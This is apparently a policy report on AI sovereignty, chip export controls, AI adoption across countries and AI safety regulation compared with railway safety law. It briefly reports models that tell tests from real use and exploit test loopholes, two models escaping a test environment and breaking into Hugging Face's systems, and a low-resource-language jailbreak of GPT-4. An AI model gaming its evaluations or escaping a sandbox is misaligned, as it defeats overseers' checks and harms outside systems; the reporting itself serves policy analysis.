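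Technology companies now sell products that promise customers more sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control over data and infrastructure, but often just change the form of a country's dependence. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and makes it easy to switch between them. This is probably a better use of a small country's money than a large data centre that would still need American chips. A government could also keep enough local computing to run a downloadable model for hospitals and other essential services in an emergency, though the model would gradually fall behind the best ones.

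### The American chip rule of November 2026

A new American rule shows how far access can depend on another state's decision. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the export control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chip shipments.

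According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By comparison, Abilene had an estimated 100,000 newer chips in late 2025. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

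The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Brazilian company building an AI data centre in São Paulo may therefore need American permission for its chips, while an American company building next door would not. This puts two of the levels in conflict, because a country that insists on domestic ownership may find it harder to get chips.

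The new US chip rule doesn't stop people in Brazil from using chatbots, and Singapore's many AI users will probably not notice any change soon. Companies that rent or buy chips in bulk are more likely to be affected. The United States announced an earlier worldwide licensing system in January 2025, declined to enforce it from May, and formally withdrew most of it with the new rule. A government planning a data centre that will take three years to build and need new chips every four years cannot know which US rules will apply when it buys them.

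## From access to productive use in firms and public services

A country can rent chips abroad and use a foreign company's models, but people inside its factories and hospitals still have to work out where AI is useful and reorganise the work around it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the supply of people who can do this largely determines which countries grow rich from a general-purpose technology.

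### Ding's diffusion deficit

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. The two usually go together, because the pioneer has a head start. A country that is strong in innovation but weak in diffusion has what Ding calls a "diffusion deficit", and people who judge it by its patents and famous laboratories will overrate it, as many analysts did with the Soviet Union.

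In this account, diffusion depends on education because each industry has to adapt the technology to its own needs, which takes many ordinary engineers. Ding, who grew up in the Midwestern town of Iowa City, told Kuo (2025) in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that what matters is how well a country connects its Silicon Valleys with its Iowa Cities.

He bases the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many mechanics who could build and adapt machinery. In the second, Germany excelled in chemicals, but American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every industry. In the third, Japan rivalled the United States in electronics, but American firms put computers to wider use. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of engineering skill from that of other advantages, such as America's huge domestic market,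 but the theory fits the broader finding that education helped countries adopt technologies.

For China, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups and averaged each country's world ranking.

| Country | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |

In 2018, over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese share. The United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding blames the state for some of China's lag, because censorship and data rules made it hard for small Chinese businesses to use foreign cloud services.

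The rankings probably exaggerate the deficit. Some of the innovation indicators are based on a country's three best universities or three biggest research spenders, which favours very large countries. The diffusion indicators depend more on what is typical across the country, and 47th is a respectable rank for a middle-income economy.

### Chinese AI use in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Ding told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind. He acknowledged in a later essay that some had since beaten their strongest Western rivals on certain tests. If Chinese firms have adopted AI more slowly than Chinese laboratories have improved it, the deficit has grown.

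Chinese consumers have adopted generative AI. According to China Innovation Watch, which cites an official report, 602 million Chinese had used it in the six months to December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. Growth slowed in the second half of the year. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* gives 515 million for June, so three-quarters of the year's new users came in the first half.

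The figures in China Innovation Watch do not show whether generative AI use is more widespread in China or the United States. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, with 43 per cent of people using it against 55 per cent, but the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, while the American one covers only working-age adults. If every Chinese user were aged 15 to 64, the Chinese share of that age group would be about 62 per cent. Microsoft's much lower estimate for China, about 20 per cent, leaves out some popular Chinese products.

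Use by firms is harder to observe. The Wire China notes that anyone can download and adapt leading Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so their developers cannot count all the users. The available evidence conflicts. Harvard D3 describes deployment as concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, which fits Ding's theory. But *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones* (Wong, 2026) quotes technology executives who describe small companies as the keener adopters. Their impressions are weaker evidence than a survey would be. If they are right, the pattern has reversed, because Ding found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations by 2020. China would also be unusual, since large firms lead adoption in Europe and America.

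Ding held to his view in an interview from early 2026, reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), predicting a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades. Under his theory, a country could have hundreds of millions of chatbot users and still fall behind. Measures available around 2020 did show the diffusion deficit, but there is too little recent data on firms to say whether it persists among them.

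### China's AI Plus programme

China's leaders seem to share Ding's focus on adoption. The AI Plus initiative first appeared in the government's 2024 work report, according to *China's AI takes off* (2026), and a full plan followed in August 2025. It covers six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public administration. In Geopolitechs' transcript of *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Professor Gong Ke said that the plan mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor chips, because the government wants to emphasise adoption.

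China's headline targets are 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. They cover smart devices as well as AI agents, although Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) describes them as targets for agents. Sales of phones with a built-in assistant could therefore do much to meet them. If officials count installations, they could reward firms for AI that nobody uses, much as early subsidies rewarded firms for car chargers that sat idle.

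The Chinese government's main instruments are infrastructure, planning and subsidies. One scheme places data centres in western China, where green electricity is plentiful. Several cities give firms vouchers for computing time. American chip controls have pushed China to use its existing hardware better. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) lists the means of doing so as national planning, supervision of local governments and wider use of cloud services by businesses.

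So far, the clearest economic result comes from construction. Caixin Global's *China must look beyond AI to fix its deep macroeconomic flaws* (2026) puts AI-related investment at about 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion) this year, which adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to growth. This figure includes data centres and power grids but does not measure productivity gains in other industries.

### Can a strong state speed adoption?

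A capable state can build computing capacity before there are enough customers to pay for it, as South Korea did with fibre networks. It can also make its own schools, hospitals and companies early users. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer regards the ability to move resources quickly as the Chinese regime's greatest strength in recent decades.

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, also sees two ways the plan could go wrong. It could achieve too little, because local governments are short of money and may waste what they have by backing the same kinds of company as their neighbours. It could also work so quickly that young people who choose a degree at 18 find their field transformed by 22, leaving a government that depends on social stability with many unemployed graduates.

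Beijing has begun to act on the second worry. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for such a senior body to call so clearly for restraint, though policy still strongly favours adoption.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that firms automate when labour is expensive and demand is strong, whereas China has weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. They attribute these problems to the Communist Party's control of resources, which holds down household income.

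Low wages reduce the incentive to buy AI tools that save labour. Suppose a tool costs $600 a year and saves 3 per cent of a worker's time. The saving is worth $2,100 for an employee who costs $70,000 a year, but only $450 for one who costs $15,000, so the second employer won't buy the tool. If it costs $100, both employers gain, and Guo and Xu themselves note that Chinese models are often free or very cheap. Low wages therefore matter most where adoption requires expensive robots or consultants. Weak demand is harder to overcome. A firm that cannot sell more will use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people, which increases the risk of the unrest that Singer fears.

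Guo and Xu go too far in claiming that industrial revolutions need democratic capitalism. Few British people could vote in the 1780s, and South Korea industrialised under a dictatorship. Their claim is also about leading a revolution, but a country can benefit a great deal from adopting what others invent.

Singapore's government faces few constraints too, but it has emphasized skills more. Since 2018 it has funded apprenticeships that turn graduates and career-changers into AI engineers, which is close to what Ding recommends. In 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 each for training courses. Small firms can claim up to half the cost of approved software. Civil servants have had their own chatbot, Pair, since 2023.

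According to Singapore's official figures, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from about 4 per cent in 2023 to about 15 per cent in 2024, and the share of larger firms rose from 44 to 63 per cent. The subsidies may have helped, but adoption by firms was also rising quickly in countries without them. Even in a rich city-state with one of the world's highest rates of AI use, most small and medium-sized firms had not adopted AI by 2024.

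### Firms in Europe and America

Official surveys differ on whether American or European firms are ahead. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compiles the figures from Eurostat and the US Census Bureau.

| Share of firms using AI | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| To produce goods or services, early 2025 | 4% | 7% |
| For any business purpose, 2025 | 20% | 17% (November) |

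The second row is misleading because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about eight specific technologies, while the Census Bureau includes the smallest firms and asks one general question. Bick and colleagues estimate that the American figure would be about 34 per cent on Eurostat's definition. In a separate survey of senior executives, the American figure was 78 per cent. The first row is a better comparison, and it shows how few firms had adopted AI in their main line of work.

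More than 35 per cent of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden use AI, compared with under 10 per cent in Poland, Greece and Romania. The EU average was 8 per cent in 2021. Since then, the spread between countries has doubled in percentage points, but average use has more than doubled, so countries with low use have not fallen further behind in relative terms.

Bick and colleagues also surveyed workers directly and found that 43 per cent of Americans used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, against 32 per cent in six European countries. The gap averaged 10.9 percentage points across both rounds of their survey. They estimated that it would be 6.1 points smaller, or about 55 per cent, if Europeans had the same mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes as Americans.

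They then added whether a worker's employer encouraged AI use. Encouragement alone accounted for 80 per cent of the gap. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the factors overlap. A large software company, for example, employs many programmers and is also likely to promote AI. Together, the two factors accounted for over 95 per cent of the gap in five of the six countries.

In this study, workers whose firms reward good performance use AI more, but that link disappears after allowing for encouragement and access to tools. Other researchers' summary of the study, that personnel management explains most of the gap, is therefore too simple. Encouragement itself is very strongly associated with use. Among workers who received neither tools nor training, 47 per cent of those with encouragement used AI, compared with 10 per cent of those without. Some of this association may arise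 because managers are more likely to endorse a tool that staff already find useful.

The gap is probably large enough to affect productivity. About 37 per cent of American workers had used AI in the previous week, and by their own estimates it saved them 6.1 per cent of their working time. Across all workers, the saving is:

0.37 × 6.1% ≈ 2.3%

The European average is 1.4 per cent. Industries that use AI more have also had faster productivity growth in recent years, though Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

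### Why similar jobs use AI differently

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Only 12 per cent used generative AI at work, and the share ranged from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5 per cent in the fifth of jobs least suited to AI to almost a quarter in the most suited fifth.

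AI use rises with a job's suitability for AI more steeply in some countries than in others. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly suitable jobs rarely used AI. The best predictor of a steep rise was the share of workers who use computers nearly all the time. Among countries with similar computer use, the rise was steeper where more workers had recently received training of any kind, while GDP per worker made no further difference.

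Income may still matter despite the last result. Richer countries can afford more computers, so comparing countries with similar computer use removes much of income's effect. The result for training fits Ding's emphasis on broad skills. Bick and colleagues found that AI training added nothing once they allowed for encouragement and tools, but they studied courses about AI, whereas Henseke measured how common workplace training is in general, which may reflect how readily a country's employers adapt.

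Henseke also tested whether AI had changed what people do at work. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. However, people whose jobs are already changing may be more likely to take up AI. When Henseke used a method designed to isolate the effect of AI, he could not detect one.

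The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a 10-point rise in AI use leading 4 per cent more workers to report new tasks. The interviews took place in 2024, when workers had much weaker models. Still, one would expect this finding if most employers had added AI to existing work without reorganising it.

### Governments as users

Public bodies have adopted AI quickly, but there is less evidence of results. GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven US federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time, which is close to what American workers report.

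In an AI trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, staff wrote emails and summaries faster, but the department found no firm evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. An official who drafts a letter in half the time will not shorten a permit queue if the file then waits three weeks for a signature. To shorten the wait, someone with authority over the whole procedure has to change it, so how much a government benefits from AI depends partly on the state capacity it already has.

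### The IMF's concentration index

In poorer countries, AI may be reaching only a thin layer of the workforce. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to estimate which occupations save time. They rank each country's occupations from lowest-paid to highest-paid and calculate an index of how far the savings go to those at the top. In its standard form, such an index is:

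index = 2 × sum of [share of time saved × (wage rank − ½)]

Wage rank runs from 0 for the worst-paid worker to 1 for the best-paid. If the savings are spread evenly across all workers, the index is 0. If they all go to the best-paid 10 per cent, the index is 0.9.

In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. A country would score 0.98 if the best-paid 2 per cent of workers received all the savings. Fan and Nguyen's version gives extra weight to occupations that employ more people, which raises the American score from about 0.44 to 0.49 but makes little difference where nearly all the savings go to one group.

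The index was lower in richer countries and, at a given income, in those that the IMF rates as better prepared to regulate AI. This is some evidence that state capacity matters, though countries with good regulators also differ from others in many other ways. Concentration is also starting to fall. It declined in 53 per cent of countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 28 per cent in the previous three months.

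Like Anthropic's index, the evidence covers only Claude and leaves out China. It also excludes businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, and its figures for time saved on each task are Claude's estimates.

Anthropic protects privacy by hiding tasks with few conversations in a given country, so where Claude has few users, only the most common tasks, such as programming, may remain visible. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every visible conversation fell into a single occupational group. This filtering probably explains some of the extreme concentration in poor countries and some of its recent decline, since more tasks become visible as use grows.

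The classification also counts help with coursework, a common use of Claude in the poorest countries, as time saved in education jobs. Some of the apparent gain for well-paid teachers may therefore come from students getting help with homework. Few people in poor countries work in offices, so the finding that AI's value is narrowly spread there is plausible, but the index cannot show exactly how narrowly.

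### Rivalry between states

Governments often justify AI programmes by pointing to a race with other countries. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether international competition speeds adoption, with data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Like Comin and Hobijn, they expect established industries to lobby against new technologies, but they add that a government worried about foreign threats is more willing to resist that lobbying.

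The main example is Sweden's railways. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for them for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Supporters then presented railways as a matter of defence, and the state soon began building them.

Milner and Solstad measure competition between countries by how evenly they share military and economic power. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.3. The study has over 80,000 observations, but every country faces the same concentration of power in a given year, so there is at most one independent measurement of it per year, and fewer than 200 in total. Other worldwide changes could account for part of the link. The theory is meant to explain why many countries adopt technologies faster in some periods, not why one country adopts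 them faster than another.

Milner and Solstad's theory may not predict faster adoption of AI. They argue that competition is strongest when many states have similar power, and they treat the Cold War, with its two dominant powers, as a period of high concentration of power. A contest between the United States and China might resemble the Cold War more than the Europe of the 1850s. They also warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge technologies less well, because leading states can restrict their supply, as the United States does with chips.

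## Safety regulation where capacity and veto points differ

Governments took decades to make railways safe, even after engineers had worked out how to prevent many of the deaths, partly because regulators often lacked staff, information or the power to act on what they knew. AI regulators now face some of the same shortages.

### Railway safety in Britain and the United States

Britain opened its first intercity line, from Liverpool to Manchester, in 1830. Parliament created a railway inspectorate ten years later, when the country had about 1,500 miles of track. Companies had to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a passenger line and report accidents that injured anyone. The inspectors were army engineers, and there were never more than a few of them.

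From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of a line that an inspector found dangerous until the line met the inspectors' requirements, but it had no such power over lines already in use. For decades the inspectors recommended block signalling, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track; interlocking, which prevents a signalman from setting signals that conflict with the points; and continuous brakes, which act on every carriage. The owners of existing lines could ignore these recommendations, and many railway directors sat in Parliament.

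On 12 June 1889, part of a crowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit the train behind it, killing about 80 people. The crew had uncoupled the rear carriages from the engine, which left them without working continuous brakes, and the company had sent off the second train after a fixed interval without checking that the line was clear. Seventy-nine days after the accident, Parliament passed an Act that let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt continuous brakes, block signalling, and interlocked points and signals on existing passenger lines.

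The American Safety Appliance Act of 1893 was meant mainly to protect railroad workers. Brakemen had to step between moving cars to join them by hand, although Eli Janney had patented an automatic coupler in 1873. The Act required automatic couplers and power brakes on interstate trains by 1898, but the federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, later extended the deadline to August 1900.

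| Law | Years since the country's first main railway | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1840 | 10 | Inspect lines and collect accident reports |
| Britain, 1889 | 59 | Order signals and brakes on existing lines |
| United States, 1893 | 63 | Require couplers and brakes, with a $100 penalty per violation |

In 1893, 433 American railway workers died while coupling cars. By 1902 the number was below 200, although the workforce had grown by more than a third, so the risk per worker fell by at least two-thirds. Total railway worker deaths were slightly higher in 1902 than in 1893, which suggests that automatic couplers, rather than a general improvement in safety, reduced the coupling deaths. The law explains only part of the decline, because some companies had started fitting them before it passed.

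The effect of the British Act is harder to isolate. In 1901, for the first time, no passenger in the United Kingdom died in a train accident. But most large English companies already had block signals and interlocking by 1889, so the Act mainly forced the slower companies to catch up. It did little for railway workers, about 500 of whom still died each year around 1900.

### Staff, reports and penalties

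The 1893 Act did not provide for inspectors. Federal prosecutors had to take companies to court for a penalty of $100 per violation, and Congress did not start paying for inspectors until around 1900. In 1901 it also required companies to report accidents every month. One provision of the Act worked without inspectors. Courts had often refused compensation to workers who knew a job was dangerous, and the Act stopped companies from using that knowledge as a defence when a car lacked the required equipment.

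Congress did better with locomotive boilers. A 1911 law created 50 district inspectors, who could order an unsafe locomotive out of service. Deaths from boiler failures fell from about 90 in 1912 to fewer than 20 in 1915. In Britain, early laws on child labour in cotton mills left enforcement to local magistrates, which made compliance practically voluntary until Parliament appointed four inspectors in 1833 with the right to enter any mill.

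So a small staff can achieve a good deal if companies must report to it and it can stop a dangerous machine. But tests of AI models are less reliable than the checks of boiler inspectors, who knew what a failing boiler looked like, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues report. Even a well-staffed regulator could therefore miss a dangerous capability.

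### What happens when nobody agrees

Until 1889, when an inspector and a railway company disagreed, a new line stayed shut but an old one kept running as before. Similarly, an AI developer needs official approval before it can build a data centre, but in most countries it may release a model unless a law forbids it.

Suppose that a step needs the agreement of five actors, and each is 80 per cent likely to agree. The chance that all five do is:

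0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

If the step being approved is a building permit, the data centre goes ahead about one time in three, but if it is a safety law, the model goes on sale without that law about two times in three.

The actors who can veto a project are rarely the ones who can veto a policy. A county that bans data centres, as many American counties have, can block a project but has no vote in Congress. Policy vetoes preserve whatever rules already exist. Tsebelis measures this by the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The set tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous and more divided, whether the status quo is strict or lax. A divided legislature will therefore find it hard to relax its planning laws, restrict AI models or repeal a safety law. This difficulty in changing rules is also why policy vetoes reassure investors.

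A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this "drift" in a 2004 article on American social policy. Congress had abolished few of the main welfare programmes, but families faced new risks, such as losing employer-provided health insurance. Opponents of reform only had to block updates to the programmes. Drift is most likely where laws are hard to change and officials have little discretion to adapt them.

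In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The European Union's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The exemption made more sense when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory.

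Whether software needs approval before use is a political choice. Many countries already require approval for software in aircraft and medical devices, and China requires it for many public chatbots.

### AI laws in December 2026

| Place | Main law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026; most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
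| United States | No general federal AI safety law | A Senate bill proposes a safety board |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |
| China | Separate rules on generative AI, labelling and algorithms | In force; no single comprehensive law |
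| Britain | No dedicated AI law | Government wants an international agreement first |

The United States fits the argument about defaults best. A federal bill must pass both chambers, which usually takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

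Congress has also failed to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them. This left room for states to regulate, and their bills face fewer veto points than federal ones. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model.

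The European Union fits this pattern less well. Its laws also face several vetoes, which alone would predict more delay, yet it has one of the world's most demanding AI laws. Tsebelis's emphasis on preferences helps explain this, since most European governments wanted a law and could bargain over its contents.

Those vetoes did not stop the law from being delayed. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies could show compliance by following technical standards, but the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and governments agreed to it by the following summer, because a shortage of technical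 capacity had given nearly everyone a reason to agree. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time.

South Korea's single-chamber parliament passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. Both main parties wanted the law, and even a constitutional crisis didn't stop it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would hardly deter a large company, though the law may still work through advice and public embarrassment.

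China moved fastest, publishing draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and putting the final version into effect that August. Companies must register public chatbots that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before release, so such chatbots are unavailable by default. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. However, the assessment gives a lot of weight to political content, so it is little evidence of how well officials check for other dangers. Having few veto points also makes rules easier to loosen, and regulators softened the draft considerably within three months.

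The argument therefore explains why the United States has neither passed a federal safety law nor overridden the states by statute. It doesn't predict how strict a country's rules will be, because that depends on what its veto players want. There are also very few cases, and the laws differ too much to rank on one scale.

### Europe's missing regulators

Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems that businesses and public bodies use (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Each member state had until August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess products before they are sold.

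Few countries met the deadline. ECO's *Portugal is not alone* reported that only seven had named a regulator by September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, found that nine had named both authorities by mid-June 2026, twelve had partly completed the process, and six had named neither.

Low state capacity doesn't explain who was late. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands had only partly met the requirement. Estonia, which has one of Europe's most digital governments, had named neither authority, while Cyprus, Malta and Hungary had named both. Procedure explains some of the difference. Hungary acted by government decree and Ireland by ministerial instrument, whereas Germany's plan needed approval from both chambers of parliament. But Denmark also needed a new law, which took effect on the day of the deadline.

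Whether a country has named its regulators is also a poor measure of whether they can regulate. Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023 but counts as incomplete because it had not formally designated a notifying authority, while Cyprus counts as complete because it gave every role to its communications commissioner. The European Commission's *market surveillance authorities under ai act* warns that the Commission may take legal action against late countries, which could speed up designation but would not give regulators more engineers.

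The Commission has stronger powers over model developers than nineteenth-century railway inspectors had over railway companies. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market.

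The EU has few staff to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 companies for information (Mills), so the unit had roughly one person per company. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

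Reporting is also weak. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and who want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

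### Rules at the source and rules for use

Automatic couplers protected railway workers wherever the cars went, but block signalling depended on how each company ran its trains. AI safety rules differ in a similar way. When a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, every country that uses the model benefits. But countries still depend on each hospital to check the model's advice before treating a patient.

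Regulating the companies that develop advanced AI takes fewer regulators than regulating the organizations that use it, because there are far fewer developers. The United States and China have nearly nine-tenths of the world's advanced AI computing power, and training a leading model takes a very large number of chips in one place. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Millions of businesses and public bodies may deploy the models.

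Governments can measure training compute before anyone knows what a model can do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. South Korea and California set their main thresholds at 10²⁶. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold drifts in Hacker's sense. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations, well below the European threshold.

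The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and can designate a model that falls below it. This discretion makes drift less likely, but using it depends on noticing which smaller models have become dangerous, and the Commission lacks the staff to do that.

### Falling costs and open-weight models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, examines how falling costs affect control at the source. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can train a better one (the performance effect).

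The table assumes that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year, roughly what Epoch AI's estimate implies once chip improvements are included.

| Years after a $1 billion training run | Cost of matching the original model | What another $1 billion buys, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 1 | $250 million | 4 times as much |
| 3 | $16 million | 64 times as much |
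| 5 | $1 million | 1,024 times as much |

The largest developers can therefore stay ahead even as others catch up with their older models. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that these developers will tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, so it is especially important that they test for such capabilities and share what they find. Governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences.

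How much the lead helps depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a company with the best model may be able to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with older models exploit them. But if an older model could help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere would not make it harmless. The threshold also has to rise over time to cover only the leading models, but fall to keep covering a particular dangerous ability.

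Open-weight models shorten the interval. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so users pay only to run the model, not to train it. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A regulator may order a company to withdraw an open-weight model, but the order won't delete copies people have already downloaded.

This makes the period before release unusually important. A government could require independent tests before a developer publishes weights, and could still regulate companies that run open models for many customers. Neither measure would have much effect on people who run downloaded models privately, or on weights released in countries with laxer rules. A ban on open models would also have drawbacks, since a country with a small budget may depend on them to keep hospital records under local control.

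### Regulating with few staff

A state with a dozen regulators can't evaluate every model its citizens use, but it can rely on work done elsewhere. Norway, which is outside the EU, plans to apply the AI Act through its economic agreement with the Union and has already chosen its communications authority to coordinate supervision. Small medicines agencies often rely on assessments by larger ones, which frees their staff to watch for problems after a drug goes on sale.

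There are still few AI standards for states to borrow. Only one of the European standards for high-risk systems exists, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. States also need people who can apply the standards. A small state could copy the AI Act quickly and still have nobody able to tell whether a hospital's software complied.

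Aviation shows what can go wrong when countries rely on one regulator. Many accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Countries that had relied on American tests could still respond to the crashes because they had kept their own power to ground aircraft.

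A foreign evaluation may also miss local problems. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When attackers could try several of these languages, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is no guide to current ones, but it shows how a model that passes its tests in one country can fail in another.

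Shared evaluation can solve part of this problem. National AI safety institutes have tested models together in about ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A country with few engineers can contribute speakers of its languages and knowledge of how local clinics or banks work, while a larger institute supplies the technical methods and access to the model. This costs far less than building an evaluation agency.

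A small state has less power to regulate AI at the source, because a developer that dislikes its rules can stop offering its model there and lose little revenue. A developer can't easily abandon the American or European market, so rules there may also protect people elsewhere, provided it sells the same version everywhere. Small states can strengthen their position by acting together, or by requiring approval in a trusted country as a condition of public contracts. Liability is another option, as the American coupler law showed, but it depends on courts that an injured person can afford to use.

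### Britain's proposed compact

Britain offered some of this help on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the expertise of its AI Security Institute available to other countries and called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would commit governments to keep AI under human control and to make developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and governments would prevent people who want to misuse AI from getting it. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

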